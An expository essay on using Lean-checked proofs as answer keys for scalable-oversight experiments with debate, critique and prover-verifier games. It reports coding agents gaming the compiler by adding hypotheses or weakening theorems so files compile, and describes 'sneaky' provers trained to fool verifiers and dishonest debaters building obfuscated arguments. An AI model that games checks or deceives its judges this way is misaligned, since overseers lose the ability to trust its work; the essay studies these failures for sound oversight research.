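# Informal and machine-checked proofs as a test of scalable oversight

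## Written proofs, Lean proofs and the problem of oversight

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI work that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively when training a model. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues emphasized supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions and adds that nobody has documented a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production. For now, the evidence on these methods comes from theory and experiments.

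Checking a long mathematical proof is a small example of the oversight problem. Suppose a model produces an eighty-page proof of a previously unproved theorem, and the judge, meaning the person or model that must accept or reject it, has one afternoon. The judge can follow the overall plan and work through perhaps a dozen steps in detail. But a single bad step can invalidate the proof, and the judge must decide with several hundred steps unread. A long proof in prose has no quick check, although the solutions to some other hard problems do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of finding values that make a logical formula true. A model that has found the values can list them, and the judge only has to plug them in.

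Mathematicians now face this situation. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results from an unreleased model. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count 722 manuscripts, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported three withdrawn proofs and fourteen that had needed repairs, a repair rate they call normal for frontier mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton are much more critical of the release. They have argued since 1979 that a theorem earns belief only when people read it, criticize it and absorb it, and they expect human attention to run out long before the manuscripts do. One can accept that last point without sharing their view of the release.

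### Helping the judge, and grading the judge

Researchers have proposed several ways to get better rulings out of a judge who has only the afternoon. Three come up again and again.

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge less capable than either of them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the models breaking the question down until they reach a disagreement small enough for the judge to settle. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that experiments with both human and AI judges have found debate more accurate than consultancy when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

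In critique, a model writes about possible flaws in a piece of work, and the judge reads this alongside the work before deciding. The critique helps the judge know where to look first. Part of debate's benefit may come from critique alone. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports experiments on code and logic problems in which most of the benefit at the time of judging came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing.

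In a prover-verifier game, a powerful but untrusted prover model has to justify its answers to a weaker, trusted verifier. The designer wants rules that always let some prover establish a right answer and never let any prover establish a wrong one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers against "helpful" provers, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and "sneaky" provers, rewarded for incorrect solutions that fool it. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The decline is a warning that training for easily checked work also produces bad work that is harder to catch.

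To test any of these methods, an experimenter has judges rule on a set of proofs with and without the method's help, then counts the correct rulings. This requires a verdict on every proof from a source more reliable than the judge. The experimenter must hide these verdicts from the judges, who could otherwise repeat them without checking the proofs. Kirchner and colleagues needed such verdicts even before testing, during training, because their verifiers learned by predicting whether a solution was correct.

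The correct answers usually come from human experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, known as "sandwiching": the experimenter picks a model that outperforms unassisted people but not experts, then uses the experts' answers to grade the assisted people's decisions. Such labels are slow and expensive to produce. Recchia and colleagues assembled five sets of them, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, because so few existed for long solutions to difficult problems. They also wanted labels that show where the error lies as well as whether the solution is right, since a judge can reject a flawed solution for a reason unrelated to the flaw.

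Sandwiching requires experts who are more capable than the model, and in research mathematics they are scarce. A new proof may have only a handful of competent readers, who need months to check it and can still be unsure afterward. In the best-known case, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, in 1998 with an argument that included a computer check of about 23,000 inequalities. According to Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, the *Annals of Mathematics* told Hales five years later that its referees could not completely certify the proof.

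An experimenter also cannot assume that the papers mathematicians post are correct. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) charts the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 unrefereed papers from before August 2026. About 6% had an error that required reworking a central claim, and another 30% had an error that was simple to fix.

Hales responded to the referees by organizing a team of more than twenty people to rewrite the whole argument in a form that a computer could check. The work took about twelve years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the labor at about 20 work-years and the result at about 500,000 lines. AI systems can now do much of this kind of rewriting in days or weeks, so computer-checked proofs have become a serious option for judging whether an argument is correct when experts no longer can.

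### One small theorem, twice

A written proof, also called an informal proof, uses ordinary mathematical prose and leaves many steps to the reader. A formal proof uses a formal language, so a program can check every inference down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. By Hales's count, its main mathematical library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that any later proof can cite. Human experts review what goes into the library.

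The kernel, a small program inside Lean, accepts or rejects each formal proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether a person, a search program or a language model produced it, and however unreliable the method.

Here is a theorem as a textbook might give it, with its proof.

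> The sum of two even numbers is even. Proof: let x and y be even. Then x = 2k and y = 2m for some k and m, so x + y = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is even.

And here is a version in Lean, close to one in the language's official tutorial, Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Quantifiers and Equality*.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (x y : Nat) (hx : IsEven x) (hy : IsEven y) :
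    IsEven (x + y) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hy
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines "even": n is even if there exists (∃) a natural number k with n = 2 * k. The theorem then takes two natural numbers x and y and the assumptions, labelled hx and hy, that each is even. The claim to prove is between the last colon and `:=`. Each `obtain` line unpacks one assumption. The first yields a number k and the fact, labelled hk, that x = 2 * k. The last line gives k + m as the number that makes x + y even, and justifies this by substituting for x and y and multiplying out the bracket with `Nat.mul_add`, the library's name for one form of the distributive law.

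The prose proof omits much of this. It doesn't state that k and m are whole numbers, and without that condition 3 would be even, since 3 = 2 × 1.5. It also doesn't state that k + m is a whole number. Lean's types guarantee this, because adding two terms of type `Nat` gives another `Nat`. The prose uses the distributive law without naming it, and the reader has to know what "even" means. These omissions don't bother a competent reader. In the eighty-page proof, though, an omitted step might take a specialist a week to fill in, or it might be impossible, and the reader can't tell which from the text.

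### What the kernel checks

The example contains four objects. The written statement is the English sentence about even numbers, and the written proof is the argument after it. The formal statement is the Lean theorem up to `:=`, together with the definition of `IsEven` it depends on. The formal proof is the rest of the Lean code. Of the links between these objects, the kernel checks only that the formal proof proves the formal statement.

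| Link | Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof to formal statement | Does the proof establish the statement, given the definitions and axioms? | The kernel |
| Formal statement to written statement | Do they say the same thing? (statement faithfulness) | A reader, human or AI |
| Formal proof to written proof | Does the formal proof follow the written argument, mistakes included? (proof faithfulness) | A reader, human or AI |
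| Written proof to written statement | Does the argument prove the theorem? | The judge in the experiment |

Even the kernel's answer is conditional on the proof's axioms, which are statements that Lean takes as true without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but a user can declare others, and Lean cannot check whether they are consistent. Lean's *Axioms* demonstrates the danger by declaring a false statement as an axiom and using it to prove that 2 = 5.

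A more common trap is `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. If someone replaces the three lines of argument above with `sorry`, Lean processes the file with only a warning, although the file proves nothing. `sorry` is itself an axiom that yields any statement, so it can be traced with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem rests on, including those inherited from other theorems. The check is worth running because Lean's editor shows its marks of approval for a theorem even when an earlier result it cites uses `sorry`.

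The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter precautions for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person writes the formal statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, comparator also checks the proof with several independently written kernels, so a bug in one is unlikely to let a bad proof through. The reference lists human error in the trusted statement as a remaining risk.

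The even-numbers example shows how easily that can happen. Most readers would take "numbers" in the English sentence to include negative ones, but `Nat` covers only 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the Lean theorem is narrower than the written one. Typing `1 * k` instead of `2 * k` in the definition would be a worse mistake, because every number would then count as even. The theorem would be trivial, but the kernel would still accept the same proof. Leech and colleagues found that about 42% of OpenAI's October results had come with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

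A Lean proof may not match the written proof even when both state the theorem correctly. *FaithSieve* (2026), which describes a system for grading written proofs with Lean's help, treats this match as a separate requirement. A formal check of a step counts as strong evidence only if it expresses the step correctly and concerns the same inference that the written proof makes at that point. Suppose a student tries to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing x = 2k and y = 2k, so x + y = 4k, which is even. The student has used one letter for two different numbers, so the argument covers only the case in which x and y are equal. An AI system asked to put the proof into Lean would very likely write k and m, as anyone who knew the correct proof would, and the kernel would accept the result. A judge who rejected the student's proof would be right, but an experiment that used the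 kernel's verdict as the answer key would mark that judge wrong.

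## How AI systems translate mathematics into Lean

Using an AI system to translate written mathematics into a formal language is called autoformalization. People use that word, and the phrase "checked in Lean", for three different tasks. An experimenter who wants to grade a judge needs to know which task the system performed.

### Three tasks

Statement formalization turns the wording of a theorem into a formal statement and leaves the proof blank, usually with `sorry`. Proof formalization also takes a written proof and turns it into a formal proof of the statement. In formal theorem proving, the system starts from a formal statement alone and looks for any proof that Lean will accept.

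For the student who wrote both even numbers as 2k, statement formalization translates only the theorem into Lean and leaves out the student's reasoning. A theorem prover that starts from this statement finds a correct proof, and it would find the same one if the student had written no proof. Only proof formalization takes the student's argument as input, so it is the only task in which the formal verdict could depend on what the student wrote. When a theorem prover fails, this shows only that it found no proof, whereas a proof formalizer that cannot continue may have reached the student's mistake.

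In practice the tasks overlap. Written proofs skip steps that the translator has to supply, so every proof formalizer does some theorem proving. A strong one can also depart from the written proof. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose their own constructions when these make the Lean proof easier. For instance, where a written proof sets a constant C to the larger of A and B, the agent might use A + B + 1, because the later inequalities then follow by simple arithmetic. Both choices work, but if the written proof had chosen a C that was too small, the same kind of substitution would have left the error out of the Lean proof.

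### From a single prompt to teams of agents

The earliest method based on large language models was few-shot translation. In 2022 Wu and colleagues gave a model a few theorems with their formal versions, followed by a new theorem, and the model wrote the formal version of the new one. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, by Jiang and colleagues, then used the written proof. A model turned it into a formal outline with gaps, and an automated prover tried to fill each gap.

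Other systems chained two specialized models, one trained to formalize statements and one trained to prove them. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the first model gets the theorem wrong, the second proves the wrong theorem, and neither can correct the other. Later systems let the models read Lean's error messages and try again.

General-purpose coding agents have now largely replaced these methods. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and keep working for hours. The usual choices are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) reports that large models trained mainly on ordinary programming outperform smaller ones trained specifically for Lean. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 undergraduate competition problems already stated in Lean, the specialized model DeepSeek-Prover-V2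 solved 47 problems, while Aleph, an agent system built on GPT-5.2, solved 668.

### Inside one pipeline

*Beyond the Library* describes Theo, a team of Claude Code agents that takes a paper from a user and returns Lean files. An orchestrator assigns the work and can send a job back to an earlier stage. One of the test papers, a 2025 combinatorics paper by Huy Tuan Pham, is a good example of how the stages work.

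An agent first extracts the main theorem, with all the definitions and assumptions needed to understand it. Pham's theorem, for example, is about fractional covers of a family of sets. A fractional cover gives every set a weight between 0 and 1 such that, for each member of the family, the weights of its subsets add up to at least 1. Mathlib lacks many research concepts like this one, so Theo writes its own definitions.

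A wrong definition would undermine everything built on it. Theo therefore uses an idea from software testing, in which agents list well-known facts about the new concept and try to prove them from the definition. If "even" were defined with `1 * k` instead of `2 * k`, for example, the agents would be unable to prove that 3 is not even, which would reveal the mistake. Several agents attempt each definition in parallel, and another agent chooses a version based on how many facts can be proved from it, whether it matches the paper, and how long the code is.

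Next, an agent writes the main theorem in Lean, and a reviewing agent compares it with the paper. Before the review, a tool removes the comments from the code, because a reviewer who reads them can be persuaded that the code means what its writer intended. Two models then make two comparisons each. In the direct comparison, the model compares the Lean code with the paper's wording. In the blind comparison, an agent translates the Lean back into prose, and the model compares that prose with the paper's wording. The statement goes back for revision if even one discrepancy is confirmed.

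An agent then writes an informal proof, drawing on the paper's own, and a critic flags missing hypotheses, undefined terms and appeals to a "standard argument". The first agent rewrites the flagged passages until the critic finds no more problems or the pair reach a limit on rounds. This is meant to keep gaps in the informal proof out of the Lean proof, which helps if the goal is a verified theorem. But it makes it harder to tell whether the original proof was sound, because Lean checks the revised proof, and the agents may already have fixed a flaw in the original.

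Other agents break the revised proof into lemmas and state each one in Lean, with `sorry` in place of its proof. They prove the theorem from these lemmas before they try to prove the lemmas, since a lemma can be true but too weak for the theorem's proof. They split hard lemmas again in the same way. For an easy one, an agent searches Mathlib, tries a proof, reads Lean's errors and tries again. If it keeps failing, it reports the reason, such as a missing hypothesis, and the orchestrator may add or restate a lemma. The easiest way past a hard lemma would be to weaken it, so a separate tool rejects any attempt that changes the statement by even one character.

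When the paper cites a result from earlier work, Theo can enter it as an axiom instead of proving it, and the reviewing agent compares the axiom with the cited result. A human referee works in much the same way, checking the paper and taking most of its references on trust.

The agents proved everything in Pham's paper except one inequality. While trying to prove it, they found a counterexample, which Lean verified, to a lemma that the paper's proof of the inequality depends on. Experts confirmed the gap. The inequality may still be true, so Theo entered it as an axiom and proved both main theorems from it. This is good evidence that proof formalization can expose a real error in a refereed paper. But the error is visible in the finished Lean file only because the agents had no other proof of the inequality. If they had found one, the file would have looked the same as a translation of a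 correct paper.

In one of two tests of Theo, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues gave it 32 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. It proved all 32, from which they infer a success rate of at least 91.3% on the full set, with 95% confidence. Lean could verify each success because the benchmark supplies the formal statements. But the benchmark supplies no written proofs. Theo wrote its own and could change them at any time, whereas in an oversight experiment the written proof has to stay fixed. The result therefore measures theorem proving.

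The other test used seven research papers, five from a leading conference in theoretical computer science and two from OpenAI. Lean accepted proofs of the main theorems the team targeted in all seven. The proofs for two papers used only Lean's standard axioms, and those for the other five needed one to three additional axioms. Human experts checked the formal statements against the papers and confirmed that the Lean proofs followed the papers' strategies. At list prices, model usage would have cost about $440 to $4,500 per paper. The team left out the algorithms that some of the papers contain, and seven selected papers can't establish a success rate for papers in general.

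### Files that compile and theorems that match

AIProver was evaluated on a larger test, with less favorable results. It combines an open-weight model of 119 billion parameters with a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. Jana and colleagues trained the model, then had a coding agent rewrite the harness to improve it. Their goal is a complete proof that Lean accepts, with both statement faithfulness and proof faithfulness.

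The test set has 771 theorems with no public Lean version. Seventy-one come from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. The other 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and Claude Code wrote the prose versions of their proofs. A system gets four attempts at each theorem and succeeds if any attempt passes. Two frontier models judged whether each formal theorem matched the original. Each model compared the Lean with the Mizar version, and a back-translation of the Lean with the prose. A theorem counted as a match only if all four comparisons were favorable.

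| System | File compiles | Complete proof of the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialized models in a chain (Kimina-Autoformalizer, Goedel-Prover-V2) | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code alone (Opus 5) | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) with the OpenGauss harness | 99.2% | 27.4% |
| Claude Code (Opus 5) with the Numina-Lean-Agent harness | 100% | 72.5% |
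| Claude Code (Opus 5) with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

The agents almost always produce a file that compiles, and they differ mostly in how often it proves the right theorem. One false alarm among four comparisons is enough to fail a good translation, so the right-hand column may be somewhat too low. But false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole gap between compiling and proving the right theorem. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in theoretical computer science, where nearly all of their system's formal statements compiled but 57–62% had the right meaning.

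None of these figures measures whether the formal proof followed the written one, because Jana and colleagues know of no reliable way to check that. Their test would also have had trouble showing what happens to flawed arguments. Mizar had already checked 700 of the proofs before Claude Code put them into prose, so few of those are likely to contain serious errors.

### What the compiler rewards

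Much of the gap comes from the feedback these systems get. Most models built for this work were trained by reinforcement learning that rewards them whenever Lean accepts a proof. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the prose, so if the intended theorem is hard to prove, a version with an extra hypothesis or a weaker conclusion earns the same reward for less work. An agent repairing a file from error messages is under the same pressure even without further training, because a change that removes an error may have fixed the proof or may have altered what it proves.

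Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* that, when formalizing proofs about numerical methods, Claude worked only toward a file that compiled until they gave it explicit rules. It added hypotheses to the theorem that assumed inequalities it should have proved. Codex, asked for Taylor's theorem in several variables, produced only the one-variable version. After the researchers reminded it of a line in their instructions, "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", Codex restored the full statement and left the proof open. Aristotle, a specialized proving agent, then completed the proof in under twelve minutes.

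In another of their examples, which looks more innocent, Claude translated a theorem about real matrices into a Lean theorem about complex ones, because Mathlib develops the theory Claude needed over the complex numbers. Claude had to be told about the mismatch before it found a way to state the theorem for real matrices and still use the library.

Jana and colleagues tried to correct the incentive by changing the reward. In AIProver's training, a complete proof of an unrelated theorem earns 0.30, the right theorem with an unfinished proof earns 0.50, and the right theorem with a complete proof earns at least 0.90. Lean checks whether the theorem is right by trying to prove it from a reference version and the reference version from it. This check requires a trusted formal statement, which seldom exists for new research. The reward also doesn't measure whether the formal proof follows the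 written argument.

Some translation errors eventually cause trouble in Lean. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used agents to formalize a logic textbook. In one definition, the agent missed a condition that the book gives only at the end. Lean accepted the definition, but a later proof kept failing, and the agent couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert found the missing condition. Elsewhere, agents had built workarounds on top of false statements, and people had to undo whole chains of results. The experts put in about six person-months and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The agents used models from early 2026, so repeating the work today might take less expert help.

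### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents finished the largest formalization so far, a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in eleven days. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard started a multi-year project to formalize a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents' proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that the formal statement matches the one in Mathlib.

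Even running the check was difficult. Buzzard recalls in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that his own machine quickly ran out of memory. The code compiled after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The only mathematics people wrote for the project was the one-line goal, according to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's timeline of the run. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked that each was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. One false lemma passed a first review, but another agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. Because the reviews checked for truth, a statement that appears nowhere in the written proof could pass if it was true and helped reach the goal.

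According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the formal proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, not the more modern proof that Buzzard has been formalizing. The match is looser in the details, and Claude had to work out afterward which written argument one finished part followed. On the sixth day, after a remark from a human reviewer, it reread that part, which rests on work by Barry Mazur. It realized that it had used an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper instead of the 1978 argument that it believed people usually cite.

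The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to the written proof's length. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed an early language for computer-checked mathematics. For the theorem about even numbers, the Lean version has about 210 characters and the prose about 150, so the factor is 1.4. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reports 129 pages for Wiles's proof and about 10.5 million lines of Lean, excluding automatically generated boilerplate. That is about 81,000 lines of Lean per page, or a factor of about 2,000 if a printed page has 40 lines.

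The factor is that large partly because of what is counted. Wiles could cite deep theorems by Mazur and others, but the Lean proof had to include proofs of the cases it needed. Length also depends on the style of the code. Theo's formalization of OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture takes 14,831 lines, while one by Aleph takes about 33,000, although both start from the same manuscript and assume the same two earlier results. By any of these counts, the Lean proof is too long for a judge who doesn't have time to read the written one.

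In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think the Fermat code probably has little ongoing value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem and mathematicians want formal proofs they can build on. An experimenter grading judges needs the code only for a verdict and could then discard it. They also complain that many of the written proofs in OpenAI's October release diverge from their Lean counterparts "in subtle or significant ways", which matters more for such an experiment.

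Smaller projects no longer need a company's backing. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) recalls taking a Lean course in late 2025 as "likely the *worst* student in the class", with limited programming experience and several missed lectures. About ten hours of class time were still enough for Taylor to later check with confidence that an AI system had correctly formalized Taylor's own papers. Two joint papers were in Lean within a month of a colleague's suggestion in February 2026, and more than a dozen others in the same research community have since done the same. Taylor uses full autoformalization to test quickly whether a theorem is correct. Some papers run to over a hundred pages and divide into five or six largely separate parts, so formally checking one part makes it safer to take risks in the next.

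However, Taylor was checking familiar work. An author knows what every definition should mean and has a good chance of noticing when the Lean proof takes a different route. A judge who has one afternoon to check a stranger's eighty-page proof has neither advantage.

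## The case for scoring judges against formal proofs

A judge with one afternoon gains little from a Lean proof that is longer than the paper it formalizes. An experimenter can still use the proof to score the judge, by hiding the Lean code and comparing the judge's ruling with the result of the formal check. The best argument for doing this is that expert labels become unavailable just where oversight becomes difficult, while Lean's kernel can check a proof whether or not anyone can follow it.

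Such verdicts now exist for mathematics that few experts could referee. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib verified the proof and issued a joint statement. *ProofVMM* (2026), a paper on auditing Lean proofs, cites that statement.

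Unlike human and AI judges, the kernel also can't be persuaded. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes earlier work in which debaters trained on mathematics under a weaker AI judge became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge. An experimenter who relied on that judge's rulings would have trouble telling the two effects apart.

Formal verdicts are expensive to produce. Theo's developers report model usage costs of $440 to $4,500 per paper, and at that rate formalizing 200 papers would cost between $88,000 and $900,000. But the experimenter pays only once, and can then use the same verdicts to grade any number of judges, budgets and oversight methods.

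Long proofs also make the judge weak in a realistic way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that debate experiments often withhold decisive evidence from the judge, for example by hiding the passage a question is about. Debate can then help simply because the debaters quote that passage. A judge given a long proof has the whole text but lacks the time or skill to check it, which is much closer to the position of someone supervising a more capable model.

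### Running the experiment

The experiment has six steps.

1. Collect written proofs of widely varying length, some sound and some flawed. Flawed proofs can come from withdrawn papers and from models' failed attempts, or the experimenter can plant a flaw by altering one step of a sound proof.
2. Formalize each proof and record the verdict as its formal label.
3. Freeze the written text and hide the formal version from the judge, the debaters and the critics.
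4. Give the judge a fixed budget, such as three hours for a person or a set amount of text for a model. Reading a debate or a critique uses up part of it.
5. Have some judges work alone and others with debate or critique.
6. Compare each ruling with the formal label.

Planting a flaw in a copy of a sound proof produces two proofs with the same theorem, length and style, so a judge can't do well by recognizing a famous theorem or by distrusting long proofs. Each judge should see only one proof from each pair.

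Accuracy is the share of all rulings that match the label. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed proofs that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound proofs that the judge rejects. If a fraction f of the proofs is flawed, then

accuracy = 1 − f × (false acceptance rate) − (1 − f) × (false rejection rate).

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a judge. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on generating verified reasoning problems, includes a small test of debate on 195 candidate answers to competition problems, of which 58 were right and 137 wrong. A judge who rejected all of them would be 70% accurate but would never identify a right answer. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. In *VeRA*'s setting, a false acceptance puts a wrong answer into the dataset, while a false rejection only makes the dataset smaller.

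An average over proofs of all lengths can mislead as well. Suppose a proof has 400 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and the judge checks 12 at random, assessing each correctly. The chance of finding the flaw is 12 in 400, so the judge accepts 97% of such proofs. If the proofs had 40 steps, the judge would accept 70%. A study of mostly short proofs would therefore be weak evidence about long ones. Plotting the rate of false acceptances against proof length shows whether a method of oversight changes this pattern. A critic who halves the number of steps worth checking lets the judge handle proofs twice as long at the same error rate, but the rate still rises with length. Under a method that scales, it would stay flat.

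The judge's budget needs its own plot because a larger budget can increase false rejections. If the judge wrongly faults 1% of sound steps, it rejects 11% of sound proofs when it checks 12 steps in each, and 70% when it checks 120.

### Three labels

A formal label can record any of three facts about a written proof, and they make different demands on the formalization.

| Label | What it records | What the formalization must supply |
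|---|---|---|
| Theorem label | Whether the theorem is true | A faithful formal statement, and a Lean proof of it or of its negation |
| Argument label | Whether this argument proves the theorem | A faithful statement, and a formal proof that follows the written one, mistakes included |
| Step label | Which step is the first wrong one | A faithful formal version of each step, checked separately |

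The theorem label is the easiest to get, because any proof of the right statement is enough. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), a paper on matching Lean code to papers, treats getting the statement right as the new bottleneck. A label of "false" needs a proof of the negation. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) stress in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* that failing to find a proof isn't enough, because the attempt may have failed because of a badly formed statement, a missing library fact or a time limit.

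But under the theorem label, a judge would get full marks for accepting the argument of the student who wrote both even numbers as 2k. The experiment needs the argument label, which requires evidence about the reasoning. For a sound proof, this evidence is a formal proof that follows the text, and for a flawed one it could be a counterexample to an inference. The student inferred that if x and y are even, then x = 2k and y = 2k for a single k, and Lean can refute that with x = 2 and y = 4.

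Some flaws have no counterexample. If an author writes "clearly" and jumps to a true conclusion that takes forty pages to prove, Lean can never show that the conclusion is false. Whether the jump is too large depends on what readers can be expected to fill in, and the experimenter has to set that standard before labeling anything.

A label for the first wrong step can be used to check whether a judge who rejects a proof has found the real flaw. *FaithSieve* defines that step as the earliest one that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. It scores systems separately on telling sound proofs from flawed ones and on naming the exact step. Getting this label from Lean requires checking each step separately. If the text derives b from a and then c from b, a Lean proof that goes straight from a to c leaves both steps unchecked.

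Lean's structure helps locate possible errors in an informal proof. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes a Lean proof as a graph of proof states, each listing the goals still open, connected by commands that turn one state into the next. When a translation that follows the text closely gets stuck, the open goal corresponds to a particular step in the text. That step may be wrong or just hard to formalize, and the experimenter still needs to establish which.

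Planting a flaw in a proof can provide all three labels together. The theorem is known to be true because the original proof has a faithful formal version, the altered argument fails, and the experimenter knows where it fails. The experimenter should also use Lean to confirm with a counterexample that the change broke the proof, since many changes are harmless.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

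The step label matters most for a weakness in debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. Recursive debate, in which the debaters keep breaking a claim into subclaims, works only if the honest debater knows which subclaim to attack. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports experiments with human debaters and judges on physics questions, in which dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

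They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, without finding its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a number X and claims that it has no prime factor below X and none above. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but would have to factor the number to find out which. If the debate keeps halving the range, the honest debater has to guess each time, and after twenty rounds the chance that the remaining range contains a particular factor is less than one in a million.

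The physics arguments followed a method that works on many topics. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the desired answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater has probably collected several false but plausible claims to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

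The judge then has almost no way to tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one. The honest debater can only insist that the obfuscated argument contains a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Checking individual steps rarely helps, because nearly every step in the obfuscated argument is also correct.

Barnes and Christiano concede that the factoring trick is easy to spot, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They consider the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones, and note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games.

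### What the theorems on debate prove

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by giving up the recursion. In one of its protocols, one debater writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent names a step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If every step has a definite right answer, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the argument is, and the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the argument's length. The result also covers arguments that the debater has to come up with, such as a new proof.

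This would be an ideal result for the eighty-page proof, because the false acceptance rate would be near zero at every length. But the theorem assumes that the debater can spell out every step, that the honest opponent can predict how the judge would rule on any step, and that the judge rules correctly on the disputed step.

The guarantee is weaker when the judge's answers are partly random. The number of questions then grows with K², where K measures how much a small change in the judge's answers can change the overall verdict. The method saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the argument's length, and a proof that needs every step is a bad case. If the probability that the judge accepts a sound step drops from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that it accepts every step of a 400-step proof drops to 67%. K is about 400 for this proof and K² is 160,000, so reading the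 whole proof would be less work for the judge.

The researchers also proved this version of the theorem in Lean, where the algorithm differs from the written one in a few details. They advise readers, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants". An experimenter who used the Lean proof to label the written proof would first have to decide whether the differences matter.

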